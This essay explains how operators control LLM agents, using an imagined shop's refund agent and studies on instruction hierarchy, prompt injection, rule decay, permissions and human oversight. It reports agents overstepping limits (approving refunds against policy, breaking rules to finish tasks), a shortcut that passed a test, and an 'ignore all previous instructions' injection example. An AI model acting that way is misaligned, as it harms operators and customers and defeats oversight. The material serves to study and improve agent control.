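# Operator control over AI agents whose behaviour is not fixed in advance

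## What it means for an agent's behaviour not to be fixed in advance

An AI agent is a trained model, usually a large language model, joined to tools. The model turns a goal into steps and uses the tools to carry them out, for example by searching a database, sending an email or moving money. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which excludes simple chatbots, where a model produces text but does not control the work. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it, instructs it and can intervene in its work. The operator cannot find out what an agent will do by reading its code, as is possible with ordinary software, at least in principle, because the agent's behaviour comes from its training, from the material it encounters while working, and partly from chance.

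An imaginary online shop deploys an agent to answer complaints and lets it pay refunds of up to 100 euros. The agent replaces a scripted program that paid a refund only when three conditions held: the customer complained within 30 days of delivery, had ticked "arrived damaged" on the return form, and had paid no more than 100 euros for the item. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible cases. The program paid in one and refused in the other seven, so the shop's manager could list every outcome before the first customer complained.

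A customer writes that her 40-euro kettle came with a cracked lid but still boils, and that she would be happy with some money back. The script refuses her because she never opened the return form. An agent might refund 40 euros, offer 15, ask for a photograph, send a new lid, or refuse her too. This flexibility is the reason to deploy an agent, but it also means that nobody can write a card stating in advance what the agent will do. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of a decision that suits an agent, because it involves judgment and exceptions, and adds that a deterministic program may suffice for tasks without those features.

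### One pass through the agent's cycle

At each step the model receives its context: the shop's instructions, a description of the available tools, the customer's message, and whatever earlier steps have added. It then produces text, which may be a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a short structured request such as "look up order 4417". The model can't access the order database or the shop's bank account directly. Ordinary software, called the harness, receives the call, runs or rejects it, and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context.

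In the kettle case, the model's first output might be a call for the order record, which shows a delivery date nine days ago and a price of 40 euros. The next output might be a call to pay 40 euros on order 4417. The harness makes the payment and adds a confirmation to the context. The model then writes an apology to the customer, and the run ends because this output contains no tool call. OpenAI lists other common ways for the loop to end, including an error and reaching a maximum number of turns.

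It matters for control that money moves only when the harness runs a call, not when the model produces one. It also matters that every output becomes input to the next step, because an early misreading of the complaint can affect every later step.

### Four reasons why nobody can list the behaviour beforehand

The agent, unlike the script, follows a refund policy that nobody wrote. A developer trained the model on text, examples and feedback, which adjusted a very large set of numbers, none of which is a rule about refunds. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, compares two ways of guiding a model. Clear rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but they fail in situations that their writers did not foresee. Trained judgment copes better with new situations, "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability".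 Anthropic mostly opts for judgment, but concedes that training may not produce the conduct it intends. It also warns that narrow training often has broad effects: a model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, may pick up a general habit of protecting itself. Similarly, a model that learned to placate angry customers might give refunds too readily, which the shop would discover from its accounts.

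Spam filters and fraud scores also have this trait, since developers train them too. Hand-written software does not, however complex it gets. When a large billing system pays a wrong refund, an engineer can in principle trace the error to the lines of code that caused it.

The agent's behaviour also depends on context, and the shop controls only part of that context. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a customer message that tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and start a refund of $1000. Ordinary differences in wording can also change what an agent does. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks in five different wordings each, and found that sensitivity to rewording varied substantially from model to model. Most of the models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, so it is odd that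 rewording could disrupt some of them. A customer who writes "the lid is cracked" may therefore get a different payment from one who writes "it came broken".

Ordinary software also depends on its inputs, and no one lists every possible input to a route planner. An agent differs in how it receives its inputs. The refund script receives three fields with fixed meanings, so every possible complaint fits one of eight cases. The agent receives free text, so a customer's account of the damage and an attempt to give the agent orders arrive through the same channel.

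An agent's behaviour also depends on chance. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the serving software usually draws one at random, a step known as sampling. If the model's probabilities work out at 70 per cent for a full refund of the kettle and 30 per cent for an offer of 15 euros, two customers who send identical complaints may get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens, and at temperature zero it always takes the most probable one.

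Some variation remains even then. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces it to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size changes the order of the additions. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. The number of other people using the model can therefore occasionally affect what the shop's customer receives.

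Engineers can remove this variation, but the system then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for serving language models. In that mode, users can also fix the random seed so that even sampled runs repeat exactly. Chance affects conventional software too. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares an agent test that passes once and then fails, with no change to the system, to the "flaky" tests that programmers have long known.

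Finally, the agent may change after the shop has tested it. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists silent model updates among the reasons commercial services do not guarantee identical outputs, and recommends freezing the model version where a provider allows it. The agent's tools can change too. If the shop's order database switched from euros to cents, the kettle's price would appear as 4000 instead of 40. An agent with a memory also changes as it works, because notes from one conversation enter the context of another. Ordinary software changes too, when suppliers patch it or databases move, but an agent's operator has more difficulty telling what a change has done, because a new model does not come with a list of altered rules.

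If the shop removes randomness, freezes the model and the tools, and gives the agent no memory, the agent will respond to the same context in the same way every time. Strictly speaking, its behaviour is then fixed, but the manager still cannot fill in the card, because nobody can work out the responses from the model's weights and complaints can be worded in too many ways to test them all. Determinism lets the shop replay a case that went wrong, but it does little to help the shop predict how the agent will respond to the next complaint.

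### A narrow range of unpredictable actions

None of this makes the agent's behaviour arbitrary. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks such as finding contacts, scheduling meetings and valuing an inventory, 1,140 runs in all. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same call, so any variation had to come from the model. To compare two runs, Yagubyan took the sequence of tools that each had used, s and s′, and computed

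$$\text{similarity}(s,s') = 1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(s,s')}{\max(|s|,|s'|)}$$

where the edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. If one run of the refund agent looks up the order, asks for a photograph and pays, while another looks up the order and pays at once, the distance is 1, the longer sequence has 3 steps, and the similarity is 2/3. A separate measure compares the details inside the calls, as the share of settings that two runs have in common. Two calls that both pay on order 4417, one 40 euros and the other 15, share one setting out of three distinct ones, which gives 1/3.

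Averaged over all tasks and models, the tool sequences scored 0.87 and the details 0.69. The final replies matched word for word in fewer than 5 per cent of comparisons. The agents mostly followed the same procedure but filled it in differently, especially on vaguely worded tasks, where the score for details was 0.52, against 0.72 on the clearer ones. Yagubyan considers the variation in details benign, because it did not predict failure and consisted largely of things like date formats and capital letters. But the amount of a refund is also one of those details, and a shop's customer is affected if it varies between 15 and 40 euros.

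Rabanser and colleagues studied a situation closer to the shop's, because one of their two test sets simulates customer service with refunds and cancellations. They ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero wherever that setting was available. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, and they often failed tasks that they had solved on another run. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models, although the newest models broke far fewer rules overall. The customer-service set held only 26 tasks, and another language model judged the violations, so the results are better evidence of a general pattern than of the failure rate an operator should plan for.

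An operator can also impose a range of behaviour instead of observing one. If the shop's harness rejects every refund call above 100 euros, no single payment will exceed that sum, whatever the model produces or a customer writes. The guarantee holds only if the check is in code and the agent has no other way to pay. It also covers only individual payments. A thousand refunds in a day could still cost 100,000 euros unless the harness caps the daily total as well. Digital Today relays an account by Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity, of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. One anecdote cannot show how common the problem is, but a limit per payment would not stop such an agent from approving many small refunds.

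### Who can change what

Three parties shape the refund agent, and their powers differ. The developer trains the model and can retrain it, withdraw it or restrict how customers use it. Anthropic, for instance, distinguishes itself as developer from the operators who build on its service and from the end users. The operator, here the shop, writes the instructions, chooses the tools, sets the limits in the harness, picks the model and can switch the agent off, all within the developer's terms of use. It normally cannot alter what the model learned. The user, here the customer with the kettle, controls only her own messages, which enter the context and so affect what the agent does next.

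In practice, these roles can overlap. An operator that downloads an open model and trains it further takes over part of the developer's power. When a shop rents a finished agent from a software firm, the firm may control the harness. Someone who claims that "humans" control an agent could mean any of these people, so it helps to ask which ones.

### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control" from "oversight", terms that operators and regulators often use interchangeably. The paper uses "control" for measures taken before or during operation to prevent failures, and "oversight" for measures taken afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. The refund limit in the harness is control, and so is requiring a clerk to approve each payment before it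 goes out. A monthly review of past refunds is oversight, because it may recover some money and improve the instructions but cannot stop payments that have already gone out.

Timing alone does not separate oversight from control, though. Manheim and Homewood count attacks that testers stage before launch as oversight, along with live monitoring that alerts a person to anomalies, because finding a weakness does not remove it. If a tester gets the agent to pay for a kettle that never existed, the shop is no safer until someone changes a permission or adds a check. They therefore claim that "preventative oversight ultimately requires control". Monitoring prevents harm only if the person alerted can intervene in time.

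The boundary also depends on what one counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector, which one can describe as a single system that includes a person or as a machine with separate oversight. A shop employee who cancels doubtful refunds each evening, before the bank sends them, fits either description, but what matters in practice is whether the employee can still stop the payment.

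*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more widely, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a shop with a perfect stop switch may still lack control if it cannot keep customers content at a cost it can afford. When the question is how much control an operator keeps over one particular agent, it is more useful to define control narrowly, as setting, limiting, redirecting or stopping what the agent does. But Chin and colleagues are right that control comes in degrees and depends on who holds it and at what level. The shop, for example, can control the size of every payment but has almost no control over the wording of any single reply.

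An agent is harder to control when nobody can list everything it might do. Manheim and Homewood point out that control needs either limits defined beforehand or a person who judges on the spot. The shop cannot define the right answer to every complaint in advance, and it deployed the agent so that nobody would have to judge each one. Any control it keeps has to come from a mixture of coarse limits and occasional human decisions.

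The shop, like any operator in its position, still faces three questions. The first is what control it has left before, during and after the agent's work. The second is how the usual classifications, from "human in the loop" to legal categories, describe this arrangement. The third is whether anyone can test if the operator has kept control, given that different fields approach the issue differently. Engineers ask whether inputs can steer a system to any chosen state, philosophers worry about a responsibility gap in which no person can fairly be held responsible for the harm, and courts ask who had the right to direct the work.

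## Control before the agent runs: instructions and permissions

The shop can set the 100-euro limit in two ways before the refund agent answers its first complaint. The manager can write an instruction, "never refund more than 100 euros", in the system prompt, which is the text that an operator places in the context ahead of every conversation. This makes the model less likely to produce a call for a larger sum. Or a programmer can set a permission by adding a check to the payment software that rejects any refund call above 100 euros. Because the check works outside the model, it makes a larger payment impossible.

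Suppose 1,000 customers a year demand 150 euros, and without an instruction the model would produce a call for the full sum in 400 of those cases. If the instruction cuts this to 20, the shop still overpays 20 times, whereas the check prevents every overpayment. But with only the check, the agent still produces 400 such calls, and it may promise 400 customers money that the harness then blocks. Most operators will therefore want both the instruction and the check.

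Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes the same distinction in an authorisation design tried out on a stock-trading program. A role prompt steers an agent but does not create an enforceable boundary, because a model with the role of research analyst can still draw up a stock order and request its execution if it has a tool for that. Shajari's design checks each action where it takes effect and refuses any consequential action that nobody has expressly permitted. An earlier check can be out of date. If the manager lowers the refund limit to 50 euros at noon, while an approved payment of 90 euros waits in a queue, software that checked the payment only at 11.55 will still send it. Shajari's design gives each authorisation a version number, and the software compares it with the current one before letting the action through.

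### How models learn to rank instructions

Other text in a model's context can conflict with an instruction, so developers train models to rank text by its source. In this ranking, known as the instruction hierarchy, the developer's own rules come first, then the operator's system prompt, then the user's messages. Content that the agent fetches with its tools, such as a web page or an email, comes last, and the model should treat it as information, not as instructions.

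*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to train a model to do this, using only system prompts and user prompts. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompts. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to train the model to work out how the two prompts relate. Where they conflict, the model should follow the system prompt, refuse the conflicting part of the request and still help with the rest. If a customer asks for 150 euros and the delivery date of a new kettle, a well-trained model refuses to pay the money but gives the date.

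This training only shifts probabilities, and nothing outside the model stops the customer's demand from prevailing.

### How often models follow the operator

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, running each conflict five times. In one set of tests, the system prompt set a rule and the user asked the model, directly or indirectly, to break it. In the other set, the user gave an ordinary task, such as summarising the latest emails, and the researchers planted a conflicting instruction in a tool's output. Some of these tests simulated whole jobs, such as that of a retail assistant, where the planted instruction was in a product description. Software marked each run as a pass or a fail, with a language model as judge where the meaning of a reply mattered.

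On average, the system prompt prevailed over the user in 84.6 per cent of conflicts, and the user's task prevailed over planted instructions in 69.6 per cent. The type of rule made a large difference:

| What the rule protects | System prompt against user (%) | User's task against tool content (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the model may call | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Which details and targets a call may have | 91.5 | 76.7 |
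| What information the model may disclose | 82.0 | 80.3 |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Format and language of the reply | 84.5 | 49.8 |
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8 | not tested |
| The user's goal and required steps | not tested | 66.6 |

A 100-euro limit is a rule about the details of a call. Rules of that type failed in about one in twelve conflicts with a user. Rules about which tools the model could call failed more often, and a ban on using any tool held in only 53.2 per cent of cases. An operator who wants such a ban can remove the tools from the harness, so in this case a permission is easier to set and far more reliable than an instruction.

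The choice of model matters more than these averages suggest. GPT 5.4 never broke rules about tools when users asked it to. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction planted in tool content, whereas Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4 per cent of them. McCauley and colleagues also tested the effect of wording on 99 scenarios where users directly asked for a violation. Average compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent when they strengthened the rule, partly by adding an order to ignore attempts to override it. The score fell to 85.0 per cent when they also prescribed the exact refusal, but the test was then stricter, because a model had to both keep the rule and give the right refusal to pass.

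The shop can't use these rates to estimate what share of its ordinary complaints will go wrong, because every scored test contained a conflict and consisted of a single user request. A refusal could also count as a pass where the rule was a prohibition, so a high score doesn't mean the customer got help. The rates do show that an operator can't assume a model will follow its instructions over a user's. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which tested rules about format, vocabulary and style on eight models, found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for some it made no difference which of the two had given the instruction. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. Altering its internal activations raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2 to 53.0 per cent, though on only four conflicts. A shop that rents a model through an online service normally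 has no access to its activations.

A conflict can also arise when nobody is trying to override a rule. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested agents on tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. When the user stayed silent, agreed with everything or left the decisions to the agent, the agents broke the rule and finished the task. When the user asked for the basis of each action, they stopped and reported back. Extra wording in the prompt provided only part of the benefit of such an attentive user. The paper attributes the violations partly to persistence, a tendency to keep working until the task is complete, which developers encourage because it improves performance on long tasks. A shop could create the same kind of conflict by telling its agent to close every complaint the same day and never to pay without a photograph, because the agent cannot do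 both when a customer has no camera.

### How instructions fade during long tasks

An agent that follows an instruction at the start of a conversation may stop following it later. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials on 12 models. Each trial simulated an engineer trying to repair a failing web application with the model's help. Early in the conversation, the model read a policy file with eight rules. Three required it to include something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. In Mistral Large 3, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73 per cent at turn 5 to 33 per cent at turn 16, while the incident number appeared in every reply. Three of the four models with data on each rule showed this asymmetry. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke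 a rule. The amount of text in the context predicted failure, but the number of turns by itself did not.

"Quote the order number" is a requirement, and "never refund more than 100 euros" is a prohibition. A manager who spot-checks replies for order numbers could therefore conclude that the agent still follows its instructions when it has already stopped following the refund limit. It is unclear how far the result applies to refunds, since all eight rules concerned format or style. The models also found the rules in a file, which has lower priority than a system prompt, so the decline may be smaller for instructions in the system prompt.

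The rule may also disappear from the context. When a conversation grows too long, many harnesses have a model summarise the older parts (compaction). Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, let them work, compacted the history and then asked for something the rule prohibited. No model broke the rule while it remained in full in the context, but after compaction they broke it in 30 per cent of runs. One rule limited purchases to 100 dollars, and the models exceeded that limit in 43 per cent of runs after compaction.

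Chen traced the failures to the summaries. Across ordinary compaction runs and runs in which an attacker interfered, agents broke the rule in 38 per cent of cases where the summary had dropped it, and in none where the summary had kept it. GLM-5.1 broke the company rules in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53 per cent when a DeepSeek model wrote them. A shop may not know which model writes its agent's summaries. Compaction weakened rules much less when training also supports them, as it does the rule against disclosing a customer's social security number. A refund limit of 100 euros has no such support, because models aren't trained to treat that amount as a limit.

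When Chen put the rule in a system message that the harness preserved, compaction caused no additional violations. Restoring the rule after each summary also brought these violations down to zero in the main tests, and took about 47 tokens. It is unclear why Gamage's models broke rules that were still in the context while Chen's did not. The reason may be length, since Gamage's conversations ran to roughly 35,000 tokens and the one long, uncompacted context that Chen describes had 5,900, or it may be the difference between rules on style and rules on actions. A check in the payment software does not depend on the context, so it works the same way after 500 messages as after one.

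### What permissions cannot express

Suppose the agent pays 50 refunds of 90 euros in one afternoon. Each payment is below the limit, but the refunds may still be wrong as a group. Perhaps all 50 customers opened their accounts that morning, or the agent mistook a harmless seam in the kettle's lid for a crack each time.

Besides capping the daily total, the shop can limit the number of refunds, as Shajari does with orders in his trading example. A cap of ten refunds a day would have stopped the agent early. But it would also have stopped the agent on the day after a delivery van overturned, when 50 customers received dented kettles and all 50 refunds were justified. The payments in the two cases are the same in number and size and differ only in the reasons for them. A programmer can write a rule for a pattern someone has already thought of, such as many refunds to new accounts, but for other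 patterns somebody has to read the complaints.

A single refund raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Payment software can compare the amount with the price and the date with the delivery record, but it can't check whether the lid is cracked. Shajari concedes that encoding a requirement in a policy does not make it a guarantee if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it. "Refunds must be fair" would be such a requirement. He also leaves to future work the harm that can result when several agents take actions that are each permitted but unsafe in combination.

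### The cost of narrow permissions

The shop could reduce its risk by lowering the limit. Suppose it receives 100 complaints a day, 70 about items that cost up to 30 euros, 25 about items between 30 and 100 euros, and 5 about more expensive items. With a limit of 100 euros, the agent can settle 95 complaints in full. With a limit of 30 euros, the most the shop can lose on one payment falls by 70 per cent, but staff must handle 30 complaints a day instead of 5. With no permission to pay, the agent can only draft replies. Each reduction returns to staff some of the work the shop deployed the agent to do. Sending more cases to a clerk for approval can also make the checks less careful, because people who approve hundreds of similar requests tend to stop reading them.

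Permissions can be broader for some actions than for others. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) emphasise whether an action can be undone. A coding agent's change to a version-controlled program can be reversed, unlike a command to a chemical plant. The shop could likewise let the agent issue store credit freely, if the shop can cancel it later, and tightly limit bank transfers.

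Zheng and colleagues set an agent's maximum autonomy by assessing what it is technically able to do. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they lower the level until it is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the company should redesign the application before deploying it. A very capable agent may therefore get less freedom than a weaker agent has within a narrow task. At the higher levels, people set goals, success criteria and limits in advance instead of approving each step, and failures then come more often from a badly specified task than from poor execution.

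### Writing down goals, stopping conditions and approval points

Programmers who use coding agents have begun to write such specifications in a standard form. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) calls this a loop specification, a document that a person gives the harness so the agent can pursue a goal without a new prompt at every step. It specifies a trigger, a goal, a way to verify the result, a stopping rule, and a memory that persists between rounds. The stopping rule distinguishes success from having nothing to do, being blocked, making no progress and running out of budget, and it never counts an error or an exhausted budget as success.

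For the refund agent, the trigger might be a new complaint, and the goal might be to settle it. Verification could require that the order exists and that the refund does not exceed the price. The agent would stop when it has paid the refund, when it finds that no refund is due, when it is waiting for a photograph, or after ten steps, in which case a clerk takes over. Its memory would be a log of earlier decisions. "The customer is satisfied" would be a poor goal because no fixed check can determine whether it has been met, so the model would have to judge its own work.

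Macedo read and classified the 50 loop specifications in the Loop Library, a public catalogue. Eighteen of them (36 per cent) include human approval, mostly for actions that are destructive, financial or external, or that affect a live system. In 74 per cent, the loop's author named the end states, and in 70 per cent the main check on the result was a deterministic test or a fixed rule. Only one loop relied mainly on a person to check the result, so most of the approval points concern whether the agent may take a particular action, not whether it has done the job well. A person starts the loop by hand in 78 per cent of the specifications.

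These percentages come from one researcher's classification of one catalogue, which is not a random sample of what programmers do. They are also based on what the specifications state, so they don't show how much of it a harness enforces. "Ask before you change the live system" is only an instruction unless a programmer makes the harness wait for an answer. Similarly, a limit of ten steps is a permission only if the harness, rather than the model, counts the steps.

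### Permission and autonomy as separate settings

An approval point changes how independently an agent may take actions, but not which actions it may take part in. Shajari therefore treats permission and autonomy as separate settings, and grades autonomy from A0 to A4.

At A0 the refund agent may only observe incoming complaints. At A1 it may analyse them and propose a refund, but it cannot cause a payment. At A2 it may make the payment, but only after a clerk or an equivalent external check has confirmed it. At A3 it may pay by itself within the limits the shop has set. At A4 it may also delegate part of its authority to other agents, for example by letting a second agent handle kettle refunds of up to 40 euros. The shop has to specify separately which actions the agent may take and for how much money, because the levels do not define either.

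This makes it possible to compare two configurations precisely. Shajari counts configuration A as no more permissive than configuration B, written $A \preceq B$, only if it is no more permissive in any respect. It follows that

$$\{q : q \text{ satisfies } A\} \subseteq \{q : q \text{ satisfies } B\}$$

where $q$ is a request for an action. Let A be an agent at level A2 that may refund up to 500 euros, and B an agent at level A3 that may refund up to 100. A refund of 90 euros without approval satisfies B but not A. An approved refund of 400 euros satisfies A but not B. Neither contains the other, so the question of which agent has more freedom has no single answer, although B has the higher autonomy level.

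An operator can also require approval for only some actions within a level. Shajari's sample profile lets a trading agent at A3 place orders of up to 30,000 dollars, but requires human approval above 20,000. If the evidence that the agent can trade safely no longer holds, the profile reduces the agent to A1 and cuts the value limit to 1,000 dollars. A shop could use the same arrangement for silent model updates, provided it learns of them. After any change of model, the agent would only propose refunds until someone had tested it again.

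Shajari proposes these levels for trading and does not claim that they are universal. The labels also vary between frameworks. An A2 agent only gives advice in the ExxonMobil framework, but acts after approval in Shajari's. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) likewise treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A later section compares its scale with other general ones.

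The evidence for the scheme is still thin. One researcher, who has applied for patents in this area, designed the framework, wrote the program and devised the tests, which used a simulated broker. In those tests, the software withdrew and restored authority as intended when he fed it the relevant changes. He did not measure how often a system in real use would miss such a change. The agent keeps its earlier authority until the system detects the change.

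## Control while the agent runs: approving and watching

Permissions cannot settle cases that depend on judgment, such as whether a kettle's lid is really cracked. In those cases, a clerk at the shop can approve each refund before the harness pays it, or she can let the agent pay while she watches, ready to step in.

### What happens in an approval

Suppose the shop requires approval for every refund. The model reads the complaint and produces a call to pay 40 euros on order 4417. The harness checks the call against the approval rule, pauses, and shows the clerk a prompt. She judges whether the payment is right. If she approves, the harness runs the call. If she refuses, the harness adds the refusal to the context and the model runs again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle such requests, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after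 a refusal. After refusing to pay 40 euros, the clerk may therefore see a proposal to pay 30.

Some harnesses also let the person approve all similar calls, either for the rest of the session or permanently. Choosing this option changes the agent's permissions, although it may feel like answering a single question.

Her answer is a decision only if she can tell a good refund from a bad one. She has to know what the call will do, whether the shop can get the money back, and what the shop's policy is for such a case. She also has to see what the agent relied on, such as the complaint, the photograph and the order record. She needs enough time to look at these and the authority to refuse. If the prompt contains just an order number and an amount, she can only check that 40 is less than 100, which software does better.

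According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, and some just ask "Allow this action?" with no context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises everything in the script, which the prompt does not show. Of the 290 reports the paper analyses, 31 involved an uninformative prompt of this kind, and in 80 the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt.

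### What a person needs in order to oversee an agent

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, lists four components of effective oversight. Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means seeing and interpreting its intermediate steps as well as its results. Control, in the report's narrower sense, means directing the agent, for example by limiting its tools or requiring confirmation. Intervention means pausing, redirecting or reversing the work in time.

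Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. A pause button is useless to a clerk who can't tell that the agent has begun to misread photographs. In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, developers mostly provided means of intervention, and sometimes of control, but neglected knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt takes far less work to build than a record of the agent's steps that people can follow. Passi and Singh also argue that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its rare failures are harder to notice.

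### Watching instead of approving

When the clerk watches the agent, it acts without waiting for her, and the harness records and displays each step. She has to notice that something looks wrong, work out what it is, decide whether to step in, and do so while it still helps. An approval prompt would at least show her when a judgment is due, but with a monitoring screen she has to work that out herself.

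The amount of text agents produce can make them hard to watch. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A person watching live would have to read them as they appeared, while the plan was still changing.

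Passi and Singh therefore recommend that developers display a few cues that reveal a failure early, rather than everything the agent does. For the shop, a chart of refunds per product per hour would make 50 kettle refunds in one afternoon obvious, while a scrolling log would make them easy to miss.

### What reviewers missed in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh did part of their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents, including Claude Code and Codex, could do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. The lab team ran the agents under set conditions and examined the outputs, logs and traces afterwards, rather than watching them continuously.

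In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the tolerance and the test marked it correct. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's procedure. A refund agent would make the same kind of mistake if it took the price of a kettle from another customer's order and that price happened to be the correct 40 euros.

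Another task was to decide, frame by frame, whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so he could see at a glance if the agent had plotted the wrong thing. But the plot could not reveal every error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code would still run, and the legs would still alternate in the plot.

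Passi and Singh use the plot to illustrate live monitoring, although they say it was not a built-in monitoring system, and the team reviewed its runs afterwards. The case shows that one well-chosen cue can expose some errors and miss others, but not that anyone could act on such a cue while an agent is working. The researchers had also designed the tasks and knew what a correct answer looked like, which most operators don't. The clerk, for example, has no reference answer for the kettle.

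The team also debated how much of the method to write into the prompt. A detailed prompt leaves the agent less room for shortcuts, but it requires the scientists to do much of the thinking themselves. Every operator faces a version of this choice, because someone may later have to check whatever the instructions leave open.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic, arguing in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight takes attention, skill in the task itself, and an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing (situation awareness). A clerk who approves refunds all day instead of deciding them herself loses practice. After hundreds of correct proposals, she expects the next one to be correct and stops reading closely, which is called approval fatigue. She also becomes prone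 to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The EU AI Act expects human overseers to guard against this bias.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train models on them, a tired clerk who approves whatever sounds confident will teach the model to sound confident. They present this as a risk and report no measured case.

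Their evidence on agents themselves is recent and fairly limited. It includes developers' own accounts of how dull the work has become, and a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced developers supervising coding agents. Those developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that people take shortcuts, but not that overseeing agents made them worse at the job. Other findings come from research on chatbots and writing aids. People mistook fluent prose for accuracy, and an early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from supervising an agent.

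The best-established part of the argument comes from research on older automation. Bainbridge (1983) observed that the more an industrial system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, even though they must take over in the situations it cannot handle. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an automated adviser for a navigation task and then let it fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure, and those who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. The same effect plausibly occurs with agents, but its size may differ. A plant operator watches a few dials with known normal values, whereas a clerk reads a different story in every complaint, which could hold her attention better or tire her sooner.

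Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine gives a person results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. The first point is convincing, but it shows only that the task is harder. The paper's evidence that people are actually declining consists largely of self-reports and the essay study.

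Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong or increase unwarranted trust, and that no interface prevents fatigue over a long shift. Still others believe well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on human preferences can't produce them if the humans have stopped judging carefully.

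Their proposed remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without the agent. An overseer can also record her own view before she sees the agent's. Another remedy is to plant known errors. The shop could insert proposals to refund items that customers never bought, such as a kettle, and count how often the clerk refuses them. This would measure her catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that she stops. Planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could misuse the results.

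### How developers approve and interrupt their agents

Most of the available usage data concern programmers, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent and reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval. A plan is easier to understand than a command and arrives before the work has begun, so people may engage with it more. They may also reject plans because of taste rather than danger.

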